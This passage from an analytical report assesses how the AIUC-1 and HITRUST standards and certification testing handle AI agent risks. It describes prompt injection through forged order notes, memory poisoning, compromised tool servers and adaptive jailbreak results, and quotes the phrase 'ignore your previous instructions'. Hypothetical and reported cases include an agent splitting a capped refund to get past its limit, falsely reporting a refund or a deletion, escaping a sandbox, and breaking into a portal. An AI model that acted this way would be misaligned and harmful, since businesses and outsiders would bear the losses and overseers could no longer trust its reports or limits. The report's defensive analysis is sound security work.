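| Prompt injection through retrieved content | Threat register (document); input filtering (safeguard); security evaluation (the company's own test) | Detection and filtering, B002 and B005 (safeguards); attacks, B001 (outside test) | Cleaning the data that MCP tools return, B008 |
| Unauthorised tool call | Least privilege (safeguard) | Approved functions, checks and caps, D003 (safeguards); D004 (outside test) | Human approval, D003 |
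| Harmful use of a legitimate permission | Human intervention (safeguard) | Rate limits, D003 (safeguard) | Human approval, D003 |
| Compromised tool or MCP server | Checks on the origin and integrity of AI assets (safeguard) | Approved servers, B006, and authentication, B008 (safeguards) | Monitoring tool definitions and sandboxing, B006 |
| Leaked credentials | Mostly in the base assessment | Detection and secure storage, A008 (safeguards) | Removing secrets from logs, A008 |
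| Invented software package | Harmful code generation is on the threat list | Protection against risky dependencies, B010 (safeguard) | None |
| Poisoned memory | None by name | None by name | None by name |
| Error passed between agents | None by name | Authentication, B008 (safeguard), which does not catch errors | Records of delegated work, E015 |
| Working around a restriction | Least privilege (safeguard) | Caps and monitoring, D003; alerts, B006 (safeguards) | Human approval, D003; sandboxing, B006 |
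| False report by the agent | Logs of inputs and outputs (safeguard) | C003 and D001 (safeguards); C010 and D002 (outside tests) | Full and tamper-evident logs, E015 |

The AIUC-1 columns follow the July 2026 release, in which human approval of sensitive tool calls, sandboxing and full execution logs are voluntary. Later releases could change that, so a buyer whose vendor is certified against one may want to check.

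### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

HITRUST's filtering requirement covers inputs from any source, including the order record that held the forged delivery note. AIUC-1's B005 requires automated moderation tools to filter inputs before they reach the model, but does not specify whether an order record is an input. An auditor could reasonably decide that it is, since the model reads it. Even then, moderation tools look mainly for abusive or prohibited content, so they might not flag a polite sentence about a supervisor's approval.

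B002 adds monitoring for known prompt injection patterns and a quarterly review of the detection rules. The monitoring should catch crude attacks, such as a note containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", but probably not the delivery note.

Two other controls come closer to the problem. Under B008, a company can validate and clean the data that MCP tools send and receive, but this control is supplemental. C006 has a core control on treating third-party content differently from the system's own, for instance by marking it as untrusted. Marking the order record this way before the model read it might have helped. However, C006 is meant to protect users from dangerous outputs, such as unsafe links, so a company could mark only what customers see.

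A company could therefore have every core filter in place and still let the delivery note through. The outside attacks under B001 are more likely to expose this weakness. B001's examples include prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls, but they don't specify where the testers should hide the instructions. B001 suggests basing the list of attacks on NIST's 2023 classification, which includes injection through retrieved content. A team that follows this suggestion would put false text in the order records as well as the chat window. The reference to the 2023 classification is due for an update, since AIUC cites the 2025 edition in its response to the Board.

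### Tool calls outside and inside the limits

Of the agent failures, AIUC-1 best handles unauthorised tool calls, such as a $900 refund by an agent limited to $100. D003 requires working safeguards, and D004 requires a third party to test them. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of the registry from April 2026, lists D004 as mandatory and an outside test report as its evidence, so a policy document alone would not be enough.

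Harm is harder to prevent when the agent is allowed to make every tool call it makes. Suppose the software company gives the refund agent a tool for emailing customers about their orders. A customer writes that her new kettle gave her an electric shock, and the agent emails the other 3,000 people who bought that model to tell them to stop using it. The kettle turns out to be fine, and the fault was in her wall socket. The agent had permission to email each of these customers, and each email was about an order.

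HITRUST's requirement on human intervention applies here, since it lists sending emails as an example of an action staff should be able to stop, but staff would first have to notice the problem. AIUC-1's mandatory rate limit would give them more time, though at 50 emails an hour, an agent left unattended from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. would still reach 700 customers. Requiring a person to approve any message to more than ten customers would work better, but human approval is supplemental rather than mandatory.

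For this type of risk, AIUC advises financial institutions to measure how much an agent can do and how fast, whom it can contact, and how long the institution would need to detect and reverse a mistake. If the software company had done this for the email tool, it would have seen that it could not take back 700 emails. AIUC-1 requires limits but not this calculation, so a company can set a limit without working out what the limit allows.

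### Tools that change after approval

The refund agent's warehouse check is reliable only if the warehouse's data is accurate. Suppose another firm runs the warehouse and provides the data through its own MCP server, which the software company approved in March. In June, an attacker takes over the server and makes it report goods as returned when the customer still has them. The agent and the payment function both receive the false records, so the warehouse check passes.

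AIUC-1's core controls offer limited protection here. B006 restricts the agent to approved servers, and this one is approved. B008 requires authentication, but the attacker controls the real server and can use its valid credentials. Monitoring tool definitions for changes is a supplemental control, and it would detect a rewritten tool description but not a false warehouse record. Sandboxing wouldn't help because AIUC-1's example covers code the agent runs and the company's own MCP servers, and this server belongs to someone else. The $100 cap and the hourly limit would still contain the loss.

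AIUC-1's requirement on checking suppliers, E006, also has a gap. It covers providers of foundation models and other upstream models. The warehouse firm provides no model, so the software company could comply with E006 without asking how the firm secures its server. E009 requires a log of connections with third parties, but alerts on unusual behaviour are supplemental.

HITRUST requires companies to verify the origin and integrity of AI assets and to inspect AI software, and it lists compromised third-party code as a threat. These requirements suit software installed on the company's own machines, where an engineer can compare a file with the approved version. But a remote server can change without altering anything on the company's side. MCP is also newer than the sources HITRUST lists for its AI security measures, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The base assessment covers supplier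 security more generally, so a HITRUST assessor may well ask about the warehouse firm anyway.

MCP is also changing. AAIF, the industry foundation that looks after the protocol, describes a version dated 28 July 2026, thirteen days after AIUC-1's July release. This version replaces sessions stored on the server with client details sent in each request. B008 should still apply because it requires authentication but doesn't specify a technical method.

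### Leaked credentials and invented packages

A shop employee troubleshooting failed refunds might paste the payment service's secret key into a chat with the agent. AIUC-1's A008 requires safeguards to detect credentials in what users type, for example by scanning for the typical format of a key. The software can then warn the employee or refuse to store the message. Another core control keeps secrets out of code that an agent generates.

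The wording of A008 also covers leaks through logs, but the control that removes secrets from logs and conversation histories is supplemental. E015 requires the company to keep logs of the agent's activity and gives user inputs as an example of what to log. If the scanner misses the key, the key may end up in a log that every support worker can open. A strict auditor could still object, because E015 calls for "data sanitation" in stored logs, but the company might reply that it removes personal data and that nothing obliges it to look for keys.

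HITRUST leaves most of the protection of passwords and keys to its base assessment, which is sensible because ordinary IT systems need to protect them too. But it also requires organizations to log exact inputs and outputs, so a pasted key can sit unnoticed in the logs.

Agents that write code can recommend software packages that don't exist. B010 has a core control on dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on, but verifying that a package exists is only one of its examples. Others include avoiding open-ended version numbers and packages known to be abandoned. A company that adopted only the rule on version numbers could claim to meet the control while its agent still recommended invented packages.

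None of the six outside tests is specifically about code. But an invented package is a hallucination, so testers could look for it under D002 by asking the coding agent for unusual programs and checking whether each package it recommends exists. A buyer of a coding agent should ask whether the testers did this.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes between conversations so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. If the refund agent did this, a customer could mention in passing that the shop lets him keep faulty goods and still get a refund. The agent saves this as a fact about him. Three weeks later, he asks for an $80 refund on a pair of headphones. The agent reads its note and requests the refund without asking him to send the headphones back.

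This is memory poisoning. Unlike with the delivery note, the attack and the payment happen in separate conversations. An investigator who reads only the later conversation finds an ordinary request. A tester who starts every attack in a new conversation with an empty memory won't find the weakness. The warehouse check would block this payment, but the false note would remain in memory and could influence what the agent does with other tools.

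The word "memory" does not appear in AIUC-1's July requirements or controls, but some of them could still apply to memory poisoning. A005, on separating customers' data, should stop a note saved at one shop from affecting another. A003 suggests avoiding persistent access to data, although its purpose is privacy. Under C012, the outside tests would cover memory poisoning if the company's own risk taxonomy included it. But the companies that most need the test, those that have never thought of the attack, won't include it.

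Of the threats HITRUST addresses, data poisoning is the closest to a problem with an agent's saved notes. It usually means corrupting the data used to train or tune a model. HITRUST also requires a company to check its data, models and configurations for suspicious changes. An assessor might count the agent's notes as data, but a note the agent saved in the normal way would probably still not look suspicious.

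The simplest defence is to limit what the notes can affect. The agent could remember that a customer prefers email, while the payment software takes refund conditions only from the shop's own settings. D003.1 would support this design because it requires checks on a tool call before it runs, but the company decides where the facts for those checks come from.

### Errors passed between agents

An agent can also receive bad information from another agent. Suppose the software company adds an inspection agent, which looks at photographs of returned parcels and tells the refund agent what has arrived. The inspection agent sees a kettle box, doesn't notice that it is empty, and reports that the kettle is back. The refund agent pays $60, which is below the cap. It followed its rules based on the information it had.

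B008's authentication shows that the report came from the real inspection agent, and its supplemental control on signing messages would show that nobody altered the report on the way. These measures stop impostors and tampering, but this report was genuine and unaltered, so they would not catch an honest mistake in it. Under A003, a company can choose to prevent an agent from silently inheriting greater permissions from the agent that gave it a task. This addresses a different danger. For example, an inspection agent might gain the power to pay refunds because the agent it works for has that power.

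AIUC-1's tests could reveal the mistake if they covered both agents together. Hallucination tests under D002 might show that the inspection agent describes things that aren't in the photograph. But if the certificate covers only the refund agent, testers may give it accurate reports and conclude that it works. AIUC-1's testing requirements don't include following an error from one agent to the next.

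HITRUST lists confabulation as a threat, which covers the false report itself. None of its 44 requirements is specifically about agents that rely on each other. But HITRUST recognises that agents and other tools extend a system's "security and compliance boundary", so an assessor has a reason to assess the inspection agent too.

The software company would do better to compare the report with evidence that doesn't come from a model. If the warehouse weighs each parcel, the payment software can detect that the box is about a kilogram too light. D003.1 allows this kind of check but does not require it.

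### Working around a restriction

Agents sometimes break a rule because it prevents them from completing a task. For example, a customer who really has returned a $900 camera asks for his money back. The payment function rejects a $900 refund because of the cap. The agent should pass the case to a member of staff, but instead it pays nine refunds of $100 each.

The customer was entitled to the money, so the shop might not notice anything wrong. But the cap was meant to ensure that an employee approved the refund, and none did. If the parcel had contained a brick that the warehouse recorded as a camera, the shop would have lost $900 despite the certified limit.

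The software company can argue that it meets D003.2, because the nine refunds exceed neither its cap on each transaction nor its limit of 20 refunds an hour. Each refund also passes a check that the amount is no more than the customer paid. D003.3 requires monitoring for scope violations, which would reveal the split if the software added up the refunds on each order. A cap on the total refunded per order would prevent it.

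D004 covers decisions beyond an agent's intended scope, so this behaviour falls within the outside tests. To find it, testers would need to give the agent a legitimate task that it can't finish within its limits and see whether it stops. Testers who only pose as dishonest customers would miss it, because the agent did this for an honest one.

HITRUST's definition of excessive agency doesn't require an attacker, so it fits the split refund well. HITRUST's least-privilege requirement helps less, because the agent needs the refund function and the problem is how it combined several permitted uses.

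Restrictions on agents that run code usually concern files and networks. An agent that can't download a file may look for another way to get it, such as using a password left in a settings file. B006 requires technical limits on the services an agent can reach, and alerts when it tries to exceed them. A sandbox to contain the agent's code is supplemental.

Even a sandbox can fail. AAIF describes an intrusion in which an agentic system escaped from a sandbox and found credentials. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. A company that checked its logs once a month, the minimum under HITRUST, could have failed to notice the intrusion until weeks after it ended. B006's alerts are better suited to an intrusion this fast, provided that someone responds to them.

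### False reports by the agent

After the payment function rejects a refund, the agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way, leaving them waiting for a payment that was never made. The model may have misread the rejection or produced the answer most likely to satisfy the customer.

AIUC-1 covers false statements both as deception and as hallucinations. C003 requires a company to prevent harmful outputs, including deception, and C010 requires outsiders to test for them. D001 and D002 set the same two requirements for hallucinations. These are core controls, so AIUC-1 gives more attention to false statements than to poisoned memory.

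The safeguards it suggests are mostly filters, source citations and warnings about uncertain answers. They work better against false claims about the returns policy than about what the agent has just done. A filter can't check the statement "your refund is on its way" without access to the payment record. D003.3 requires the company to log the tool calls, but no control requires it to compare the agent's statements with that log. The software company could avoid the problem by having the payment software generate the confirmation message.

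The comparison also matters when the agent reports to staff, such as when a manager asks how many refunds it refused that day and why. The count should come from the log. The reasons are harder to verify, because a model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the steps that produced that behaviour.

AIUC made this point to the Financial Stability Board, advising institutions to treat a model's account of its reasoning as unverified and to rely on records of what the agent read, which tools it called, what they returned, which permissions it used and who approved its actions. AIUC-1 has a control for keeping nearly all of these records, but it is supplemental, and its examples still include "reasoning traces where available". HITRUST is stricter about some of them, because it requires logs of inputs and outputs, which should include the order record and the delivery note in it.

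Logs are a useful check only if the agent can't change them. Tamper-evident logging is also supplemental under E015. The refund agent has no obvious way to alter its log, since ordinary payment software writes it. A coding agent that can edit files on the computer where its log is stored might be able to alter it, so a company seeking certification for such an agent should choose tamper-evident logging even though the certificate doesn't require it.

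### What AIUC asks of banks

AIUC's advice to the Board lists eight outcomes that controls on agents should achieve. AIUC-1's core controls closely match some of them, including approved tools, checks on each call and transaction limits. The table shows the outcomes where AIUC asks more of banks than of companies that hold its certificate.

| AIUC's advice to the Board | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|
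| Each agent has its own identity, so that its actions are traceable to it | Supplemental (A003) |
| Controls prevent or detect unsafe delegation | Supplemental, for inherited permissions (A003) |
| Controls prevent or detect manipulation through memory | Not mentioned |
| Staff can pause or restrict the agent, and the institution tests that this works | Freezing the system is an example in failure plans; user intervention is optional (C009) |
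| Tests cover interactions between agents, and recovery | Not named in any testing requirement |
| Records let investigators reconstruct what happened | Basic logs are core; full records are supplemental (E015) |

AIUC can reasonably defend some of these differences. Its advice concerns financial institutions, and it recommends the most thorough review for material or high-risk uses. AIUC-1 also has to suit simpler agents, such as one that tells callers when a shop opens. Testing how that agent interacts with other agents would waste money if it never contacts any.

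But AIUC-1 already adjusts its requirements to what an agent can do, and AIUC could do the same for memory and connections between agents. It would require a memory test for an agent that saves notes and moves money, but not for one without memory. The lack of a tested off switch is harder to defend, since any agent that can pay out money may need to be stopped.

Until AIUC makes such changes, a company can close most of the gaps voluntarily. It can choose the supplemental controls and add memory poisoning and errors between agents to its risk taxonomy, so that the quarterly tests cover them. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether a vendor has done this and would need to check the audit report.

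### When an agent harms an outsider

An agent can also harm people who have no dealings with the company that runs it. Two invented cases show which controls would apply.

In the first case, a company tests a research agent on questions about unsolved crimes, and the agent submits a false tip through a form on a police website.

B006 is the most relevant core control in AIUC-1. The agent could not have sent the tip if it had been limited to approved services that excluded the police site. A short list of approved sites is impractical for an agent that has to research the open web, but D003.1 could allow such an agent to open any page while blocking it from submitting forms. Requiring human approval before each submission, under D003.4, would allow more tasks and still protect the police, but that control is supplemental.

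The case also points to a gap in AIUC-1's testing rules. C002 requires companies to test an agent before deployment, but no core control requires them to isolate the test from the outside world. Before testing its refund agent with forged approvals, the software company should connect the agent to a copy of the payment service that moves no money.

In the second case, an agent that is supposed to collect published health statistics breaks into a health insurer's data portal to get more of them.

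B006 would apply here too, to keep the agent away from the portal and to raise an alert when it tried to connect. If the agent got in with a password it had found, the limits on data access in A003 and the protection of credentials in A008 would also be relevant. If it exploited a flaw in the portal's software, the closest requirement would be F001, which covers the use of AI for cyberattacks. But F001's core control, like the one on catastrophic misuse in F002, requires only the model developer's own test results, which don't show what this particular agent can reach. Software that detects and blocks malicious requests is supplemental under F001, and it is meant to detect people misusing the agent, so it might not catch an agent that exceeds its limits on its own.

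HITRUST's threat list mainly covers attacks on an AI system, whereas the insurer in this case needs protection from the system itself. The entry that fits is excessive agency, and its least-privilege requirement could justify cutting the agent's access to outside sites. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to find and correct the cause afterwards.

AIUC-1 does not clearly require a company to warn an outsider whose website its agent has misused. The plan for harmful outputs, E002, concerns harm to customers, and the police in the first case are not customers. The plan for security breaches, E001, must include notification procedures, but its examples of whom to notify are customers, regulators and vendors. A privacy law might require the company to notify the owner of a health portal, but probably not a police department that received one false tip. A company could solve this by stating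 in both plans who will contact an affected third party and within how many days.

AIUC also advised the Board that institutions should record how they detected each incident and how long detection took. AIUC-1 does not require certificate holders to do this. They must track how long they take to fix problems that outside testers find, but an agent's mistakes in real use can go unnoticed for months without breaching any deadline in the standard.

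## How much can certification testing show about an agent's behaviour?

AIUC's tests are good at exposing faults that occur often. They are weaker evidence that a rare failure won't happen, or that an attacker who keeps rewording a delivery note won't eventually get a refund. A busy shop could still have more than a hundred bad conversations a year even if its agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure.

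### How AIUC builds and scores a test

The best-known figure for AIUC's testing, more than 5,000 simulations, comes from one customer. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to Limebear. The number varies by agent, although *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* presents the figure as a general requirement. The automation company UiPath's agent was tested on more than 2,000 scenarios, according to ai-era.pages.dev, and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, went through more than 3,000 evaluations, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.

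In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's Kvist says that the company starts from a database of incidents. It includes the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and more speculative cases such as a research paper in which chatbots tried to blackmail users in experiments. AIUC sorts these by kind of harm and kind of attack, and adds newly published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules.

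In Security & GRC Decoded's *The Trust Gap in AI*, David Meyer, who works on AIUC's commercial side, explains the next step, in which each scenario pairs a risk with a type of attack. For the refund agent, one might pair an unauthorised refund with a false approval in an order record. AIUC chooses a mix of scenarios that it thinks represents what the agent faces in production, then runs the prompts, grades the answers and calculates how often the agent misbehaved. Some tests are voice conversations or texts in foreign languages, and some run to thousands of lines.

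Meyer calls this black-box testing because the testers look only at inputs and outputs. The auditors' review of the code and settings is the white-box half of the assessment.

According to Meyer, AIUC runs enough prompts to achieve "statistical significance". That phrase means little without a target failure rate, and neither interview gives AIUC's. A sample can be large enough to show that an agent fails less than once in a hundred attempts but far too small to show that it fails less than once in ten thousand.

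### What counts as a pass, and what buyers see

The July 2026 requirements set no pass mark for the outside tests, and AIUC's staff don't give one in the interviews. When Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution and an investor in AIUC, asked how the testers know when to stop, Kvist said it was a judgment call that weighs cost and effort against confidence. It is therefore unclear whether Harvey, which "passed" 3,000 evaluations, failed none of them or some acceptable number.

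Kvist says the report presents the results and leaves the decision to the buyer, because a hospital and a retailer accept different risks. That is reasonable if the buyer gets enough detail. Meyer says the audit report is about 100 pages long, that certified companies typically share it with customers, and that AIUC adds new results each quarter. Limebear says the standard produces pass and fail rates for each risk category.

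A shop might read in such a report that the refund agent failed 3 of 400 tests of its tool calls. To interpret that, it would also need to know:

- how many different attacks the 400 tests contained;
- whether people or software graded the answers, and how often the graders made mistakes;
- whether the three failures came before or after the last round of fixes;
- what the agent did in each of the three.

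Neither the interviews nor the July text gives the grading method or the mix of scenarios. The host of Security & GRC Decoded asked whether the prompts are public, and Meyer replied by explaining how the tests fit each customer's context. AIUC has a good reason to keep the prompts private, because a vendor who had seen them could train its agent to refuse exactly those. B001 also calls for restricted access to test records. But a report could state the number of distinct attacks without printing any of them. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank's evidence on a high-risk system might include test methods, conditions, data, acceptance criteria and limitations, and a shop could reasonably ask for the same.

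### What 5,000 clean results would mean

Suppose the refund agent goes through 5,000 tests and fails none. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

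(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 trials, the rule gives 3/5,000, or 0.06%. An agent with that failure rate would fail in about 120 of 200,000 conversations, but would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 5,000 trials.

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average 417 for each of the 14 categories, so the results for a single category rest on a much smaller sample. If the agent failed none of the 417 tests in a category, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 0.7%. With 100 tests, it would be about 3%. For a shop worried about refunds, the number of refund tests is therefore more useful than the total.

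An attacker can keep trying, unlike an honest customer who asks for a refund once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.06%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate | Attacker's chance in 1,000 tries at that rate |
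|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 417 | 0.7% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 6% |

The last two columns assume that the agent is as bad as the bound allows. It may be much better, but the test can't show that.

The tests do find failures. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that fixes often reduce failure rates by 90%. If a fix cut a 25% rate to 2.5%, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 28 tries. That rate is far too high if the model is the only safeguard against someone using a forged note to get $900.

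### Similar tests count for less

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true in tests of AI agents. Suppose testers write 50 attacks and reword each one 100 times to make 5,000 prompts. An agent that resists one wording will probably resist many of the others, so most of the rewordings add little information.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each attack has m versions and the results within an attack have a correlation of r, then n trials give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 prompts are equivalent to about 99 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures then rises from 0.06% to about 3%.

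Repeating the same prompt has a similar limit. Dattani points out in Security & GRC Decoded that AI systems are partly random, which is why AIUC runs its tests thousands of times. Repetition measures how often the agent obeys a particular forged note, but not how it would respond to a note the testers didn't try.

Test results can predict an agent's behaviour only if the trials also resemble real use. AIUC's simulations are adversarial, but most customers are honest. Suppose 200 of the shop's 200,000 yearly conversations are attacks and 2.5% of those attacks succeed, causing five bad refunds. If the agent also misreads the refund rule in one of every thousand honest conversations, that adds about 200 more. A test made up only of attacks would miss this larger problem. Meyer is therefore right to aim for a representative mix, but the shop needs to see the mix to know whether it matches its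 own customers.

### Attackers who adapt

The test statistics apply only to prompts drawn from the same pool as the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal looks for prompts the pool lacks, and better sampling can't solve that problem.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Labenz raised the study with AIUC's founders and summed up the human attackers' results as "basically 100% undefeated".

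Kvist did not dispute this. He replied that any system can be breached with enough effort, as in ordinary cybersecurity, and that AIUC runs several rounds in each audit and adds new attacks every quarter. This fairly describes what security testing can offer, but it also means that a low failure rate in a report covers only the attacks known that quarter. It would help buyers to know how long skilled people spent trying to beat the agent's defences after the company's last fix.

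In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a tool-using agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across hostile instructions while doing ordinary tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, developed through red-teaming with the UK AI Security Institute, succeeded 81% of the time. Testing with only the existing attacks would therefore have understated the highest success rate about sevenfold. The model is now old, and newer ones may resist both attacks.

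CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% figure suggests that attacks succeeded easily on some tasks and kept failing on others however often they were repeated. A shop can't tell from the average whether paying a refund is one of the tasks that are easy to attack.

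CAISI's staff also spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly to fix bugs in its hijacking scenarios. A faulty scenario can make an agent look safe when the attack could not have worked, so testers need to check their scenarios for faults.

Attackers can now automate the search for vulnerabilities. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes automated research that discovered vulnerabilities in production agents. A thousand attempts may therefore take an attacker little effort, unless the company limits how often one customer can try.

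### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with the open-source framework OpenClaw. They gave the agents email accounts, long-term memory, access to chat servers and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

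The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. They wanted to establish which failures were possible, which takes only one example of each, so they didn't calculate a failure rate. Several of their cases would be easy to grade wrongly in a certification test.

In one case, an agent managed the mailbox of an invented owner. One email, a request for reimbursement for returned shoes, contained a social security number, bank details and medical information. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it supplied it with all of these details included. The agent would have passed a test that contained only the direct request.

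In another, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests, it reset its own email setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, but a grader who read only the conversation would have believed the agent.

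Another researcher blamed the same agent for a privacy violation and claimed to be short of time. The agent then gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, followed by the text of nine of them. The pressure built up over the conversation, so no single message would have made a convincing test prompt.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One, for example, refused to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues describe the system as early-stage, and it had no restrictions on tool use, so a product with AIUC-1's core controls should do better. A shop therefore can't use the study to estimate how often a certified agent fails, but the study does show how much people can find in two weeks without a list of scenarios.

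### Where the test differs from the shop

According to Limebear, AIUC tests the production system, which avoids one common weakness, but the test data may still be unrealistic. A tester's account might contain a single order placed that morning, while a real customer may have six years of orders, notes from three couriers and an unresolved complaint. The agent has to check the refund rule's conditions against all that material, and a false approval is harder to spot among 30 genuine notes.

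Government institutes are still working out how much such differences matter. Singapore AISI (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. They agreed on the agent's main features and the evaluation criteria, but each built its own environment to see whether that changed the findings. UK AISI describes a multi-country exercise that focused on testing methods because earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could greatly change the results. Two honest testers could therefore find different failure rates for the same refund agent. AIUC was experimenting with certifying an agent as a specific customer has set it up, which Kvist called the maximum level of assurance a company can get.

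Long tasks give small errors more chances to cause harm. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand steps. In a five-step refund conversation, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.5%. If the same agent reconciles a month of refunds in 500 steps, the chance is about 39%. An agent could therefore score very well on short tests and still be unfit for the longer job. Mistakes in long tasks also aren't independent, since an agent that misreads an order early on may base every later step on that error.

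**Models may recognise a test.** If 40 customers with similar names all return $900 cameras on the same afternoon, a capable model could infer that the orders aren't real. It might then be more careful than usual, which would make the test result better than its normal behaviour warrants. It might also treat the payments as harmless because no real money seems to be at stake, and so fail the test even though it would behave correctly in real use. Testers can reduce the problem by making the orders varied and realistic and by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from real use. A cap in the payment function works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

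**Past incidents** are a sensible starting point for tests, but they over-represent failures that somebody has noticed and published. A chatbot that invents a refund policy makes the news, while an agent that splits one refund into nine may go unreported because the customer is happy. AIUC's use of research papers and its quarterly updates partly offset this. But because AIUC tests every certified agent, an attack its staff haven't thought of could be missing from all the reports.

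### What the tests do well

By the same arithmetic, tests are much more likely to find common faults. If a forged note fools the refund agent 25% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 99.7% chance of exposing the weakness. A fault that appears once in a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance of showing up at least once in 500 tests. Labenz observed that many AI applications began as weekend projects with no protections, and a few hundred attacks are enough to reveal that.

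A failed test also gives the company something specific to fix. A log of six unauthorised payments is hard to dispute and gives an auditor more to discuss with the engineers than a statement that the agent "resists manipulation". The 90% reductions that Kvist reports come from AIUC's own account and may partly reflect retests that resembled the original attacks. They are still plausible, because many companies start without basic measures such as input filters, and adding one should block many crude attacks.

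Repeated tests are also good at catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Keeping some of the prompts the same helps with this. If the agent resisted all 40 false approvals in March, and a model update then let one in ten succeed, repeating the test in June would have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one failure. Small changes are harder to detect. If the failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, 5,000 trials would produce about ten failures instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

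Because the payment function enforces the $100 cap, testers don't have to estimate how often a forged note fools the agent into requesting $900. They can instead look for ways around the cap, such as several small refunds on one order or a second payment tool. A few dozen such attempts are more useful to a camera shop than 5,000 conversations without a failure by an agent that has no cap.

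## What does the insurance tied to a certificate cover, and who bears the loss?

AIUC offers insurance to companies with certified agents. The insurance covers failures that AIUC's tests miss, and established insurers pay the claims. AIUC helps them set the price and expects to earn less if claims are high. Published accounts of the first policy name some of the failures it covers, but not its limit, its exclusions or the insurer.

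### From test results to a price

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses. Few such records exist for AI agents, and companies often absorb small losses without telling an insurer, as Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution. Testudo, a rival startup, told Insurance Times that many insurers had called AI cover "an impossible market" because there was no data, but Testudo says it has some data.

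AIUC uses test results instead. If testers get an agent to leak customer records in 2 of 100 attempts, an insurer can combine that rate with what it already knows about the cost of data leaks. The insurer uses the result in underwriting, which means deciding whether to accept a risk and on what terms, including the premium (the price of the policy).

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that both the cost and availability of cover depend on the audit results. Kvist compared this to the discount drivers get for airbags, but Goldman reports only that agents passing the audit "could" get better terms. AIUC has given no figures for how much a better result saves.

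Dattani also suggested parametric cover, which pays a fixed sum as soon as a defined event occurs. For the refund agent, the event could be any refund above $100 without staff approval, which would appear in the payment log. The shop could collect without a court deciding who was at fault, but the fixed sum might be far more or less than its loss.

### What the ElevenLabs policy covers

ElevenLabs announced the first policy on 11 February 2026, in AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). ElevenLabs is the policyholder, and the policy covers its voice agents. The company's example of an insurable loss is an agent giving a customer incorrect information, and it says its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee".

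TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists cover for financial loss from hallucinations, leaked data and unauthorised advice. It adds that companies such as ElevenLabs name their top three to five risks and buy cover for those. A policy may therefore cover far fewer risks than AIUC-1 addresses. For example, a vendor that chose cover for wrong answers might have none for unauthorised payments.

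AIUC's general offer is broader. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job-seekers, also lists intellectual property infringement, damage to reputation and faulty tool actions such as incorrect refunds. VentureBeat adds discriminatory hiring decisions. These lists date from 2025 and describe what AIUC was selling, so they don't show what ElevenLabs bought.

A policy's exclusions, the losses it will not pay for, matter as much as what it covers. An insurer might cover unauthorised refunds but exclude those that follow an unreported change. The software company that added bank transfers in May without telling anyone could then be uninsured for the payments most likely to go wrong.

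The retention is the part of each loss the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Why You Should Join gives a hypothetical example in which an agent pays out several thousand dollars in unauthorised refunds, and the policy covers the loss after the retention. With a retention of $10,000, the policy would pay nothing for that incident or for the $900 camera. This kind of insurance is for large losses, so the company still has to prevent small ones.

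### Whether the shop can claim

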